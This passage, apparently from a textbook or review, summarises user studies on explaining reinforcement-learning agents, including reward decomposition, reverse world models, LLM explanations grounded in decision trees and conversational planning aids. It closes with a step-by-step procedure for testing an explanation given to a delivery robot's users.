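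Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different priorities on a simulated motorway, using the same three types of reward as in Septon and colleagues' study. Participants saw four situations per agent and then judged, for pairs of rewards, which one the agent prioritised. In the first study, the researchers recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115, each of whom saw one type of explanation throughout. In the second, they recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of 49, and each participant saw all three types, each with a different agent.

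| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent only | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Alternative outcomes and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

In both studies, showing both explanations was significantly better than showing either alone (p < 0.001). The bars showed people what the agent expected to gain, and the videos showed what that looked like on the road.

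Asking people only which explanation they liked would have led Amitai and colleagues to recommend the wrong one. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked alternative outcomes first and 26 ranked the combination last, with one calling it "too confusing". Yet participants answered 40% of the questions correctly with alternative outcomes and 63% with the combination. Satisfaction scores were no better a guide. In the first study, participants who saw only videos of the agent reported the highest average satisfaction and got the fewest answers right, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

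The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have helped participants, but the first study didn't have this problem and got nearly the same result. The choice of situations seems to matter more. When Amitai and colleagues showed situations the agent met often, instead of those where its choice of action mattered most, people given a single explanation sometimes did no better than guessing.

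### Finding the cause of a failure

Developers often want to know what caused an agent to fail. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simulated world with strange recipes, some of which used lava. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agent fail or waste time. Seventy participants had to work out what had changed.

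All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent at work. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent would have expected to see before taking the right action. A reverse world model produced these images. It predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed, whereas an ordinary world model, like a transition function, predicts the next state from the current state and action.

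Participants picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. People who saw the generated images were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't, and the two groups took about the same time. The images helped in all four scenarios. Accuracy was lowest when an object that the recipe didn't need had been removed, at 27.0% with the images and 3.0% without.

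The effect is large, but the experiment suited the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that it would fail when something moved. The agent's expectations therefore closely resembled a picture of the original kitchen, and participants could look for what had moved. An agent trained in many kitchens would have less definite expectations.

The group with the images also reported a lower mental workload, more satisfaction and more trust in the agent. The first two are welcome, but the extra trust is harder to interpret, because the agent had gone wrong in every scenario they saw.

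### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn rules or numbers into fluent sentences, but it may invent details. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* by first fitting a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes/no questions, to an agent's observed behaviour. The language model receives only the questions and answers that led to the current action and has to explain the action from those.

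In one study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move in a simulated rescue, where a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Each explanation came from the tree-based method, a language model that had seen only examples of the agent's past behaviour, a template that listed the tree's rules, or a human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, the template or the example-based explanations. Results with human explanations did not differ significantly from those with tree-based ones, although a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Still, participants preferred the human explanations to the tree-based ones. They showed no clear preference between the tree-based and example-based explanations, even though the example-based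 ones had led to worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because those explanations could have been true of some other agent.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false information in the explanations. The marks had no significant relationship to the actual errors, and they conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because the odds of a false explanation being marked could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the odds for a true one to ten times as high. Still, a designer shouldn't count on users to catch the errors.

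A separate check used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to write explanations and then predict the next action from them. One of the agents followed a fixed route and ignored all victims and rubble. Given examples of this agent's behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time but identified the strategy in only 5% of cases. It detected the agent's movement north and south, but not that the agent was ignoring the emergency. With the tree's rules, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted only 40% of the actions correctly. A test based on next actions alone would therefore have ranked the explanations written from examples higher, even though they rarely identified the strategy.

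Conversation may help people ask for what they need. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 possible activities was worth some points, but many activities clashed, and the aim was to find the compatible set worth the most points. The task involved no chance or discounting. Sixty-five people picked questions about the clashes from a fixed list and got template answers. The other 66 could ask questions in their own words, and a language model translated between them and the same underlying calculations.

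The conversation group averaged 20.8 points out of 27, and the template group averaged 20.5. Given how much scores varied, the true effect of conversation could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8. Yet the conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

People in the conversation group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such pattern in the template group. The questions may not have caused the higher scores, because keen participants may both ask more and plan better. Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because an earlier study had found this kind of explanation better than none. They also excluded anyone who never used the explanations, so we can't conclude much from the results about people who would ignore them.

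### Written directions under uncertainty

People's opinions of explanations sometimes agree with their performance. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on finding hidden treasure and registered their hypotheses in advance. First, 50 people who could see a whole map wrote directions for a partner who would see only the nearby area. They produced 1,200 explanations for 24 maps.

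A language model translated each explanation into suggested actions (roughly a policy) and a map of each location's value (roughly a value function). A simulated planner then tried to follow the explanation. An explanation scored well if the planner reached the treasure, took a short route and rarely needed a new translation. Zhou and colleagues used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map.

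Another 50 people rated the chosen explanations, 50 searched without explanations, and 150 searched with one explanation per map. Explanations shortened the search by 7.7 steps on average. Among people who received explanations, each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened the search by about 3.7 steps. Ratings also rose from bad to medium to good explanations.

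Searches took 25.1 steps when the explanation included what to do and 33.8 when it didn't. People rated instructions alone lower on hard maps, but their ratings didn't fall for explanations that also described where the treasure was. This makes sense, because somebody who takes a wrong turn can no longer follow "up twice, then left" but can still head for the top-left corner.

The simulated planner could not fully replace human judges. It did poorly with 15 explanations that people rated highly. These were about twice as long as the 19 explanations that it followed well but people did not rate highly. Zhou and colleagues also studied directions for a person to follow, but the delivery robot's owner needs to know whether people can judge an agent's decisions, which is a different skill.

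### A procedure for the delivery robot

Suppose the owner wants to test a message telling employees that half of all trips on a low battery strand the robot.

1. Choose the decision that the explanation has to support. Here it is whether to overrule the robot when it heads for its charger. The test should include cases where overruling is right, such as a robot with a new battery that has a risk of only 0.05 but still plans with the old figure. Otherwise, employees could get a perfect score by always agreeing with the robot.
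2. Check the explanation against the agent's actual policy. If the risk is the reason for recharging, then lowering it to 0.05 in the robot's model should make the robot work, as it does in Ana's model. This is harder when the explanation comes from a simplified copy of the agent. Zhang and colleagues' decision trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue task, but only 75% to 78% of the time in two others. They generated explanations only when the actions matched, which still doesn't guarantee that the reasons did.
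3. Assign people at random to groups, including one that sees everything except the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a group to show how well people do by guessing or by using common sense. A further group could read a message of the same length with no useful content, to check that the information itself makes the difference.
4. Score the decisions by their consequences as well as by the number correct. Wrongly overruling the robot once loses 7.57 with the old battery, while wrongly letting it recharge once loses 1.73 with the new one, assuming the best choices afterwards. If the two batteries are equally common, an employee who always overrules the robot and one who never does are both right half the time. But the first loses 3.79 per decision on average and the second only 0.87.
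5. Record satisfaction, trust and confidence separately from performance. They can show whether employees are likely to use the explanation, and whether they are confident when they are wrong. An employee who is sure of a wrong answer may be more dangerous than one who never saw the explanation.
6. Fix the main measure and the number of participants in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in correct decisions, the owner needs about 170 people per group if each makes one decision. Several decisions per person would reduce that number, but the analysis must then allow for the fact that one person's answers tend to resemble each other.
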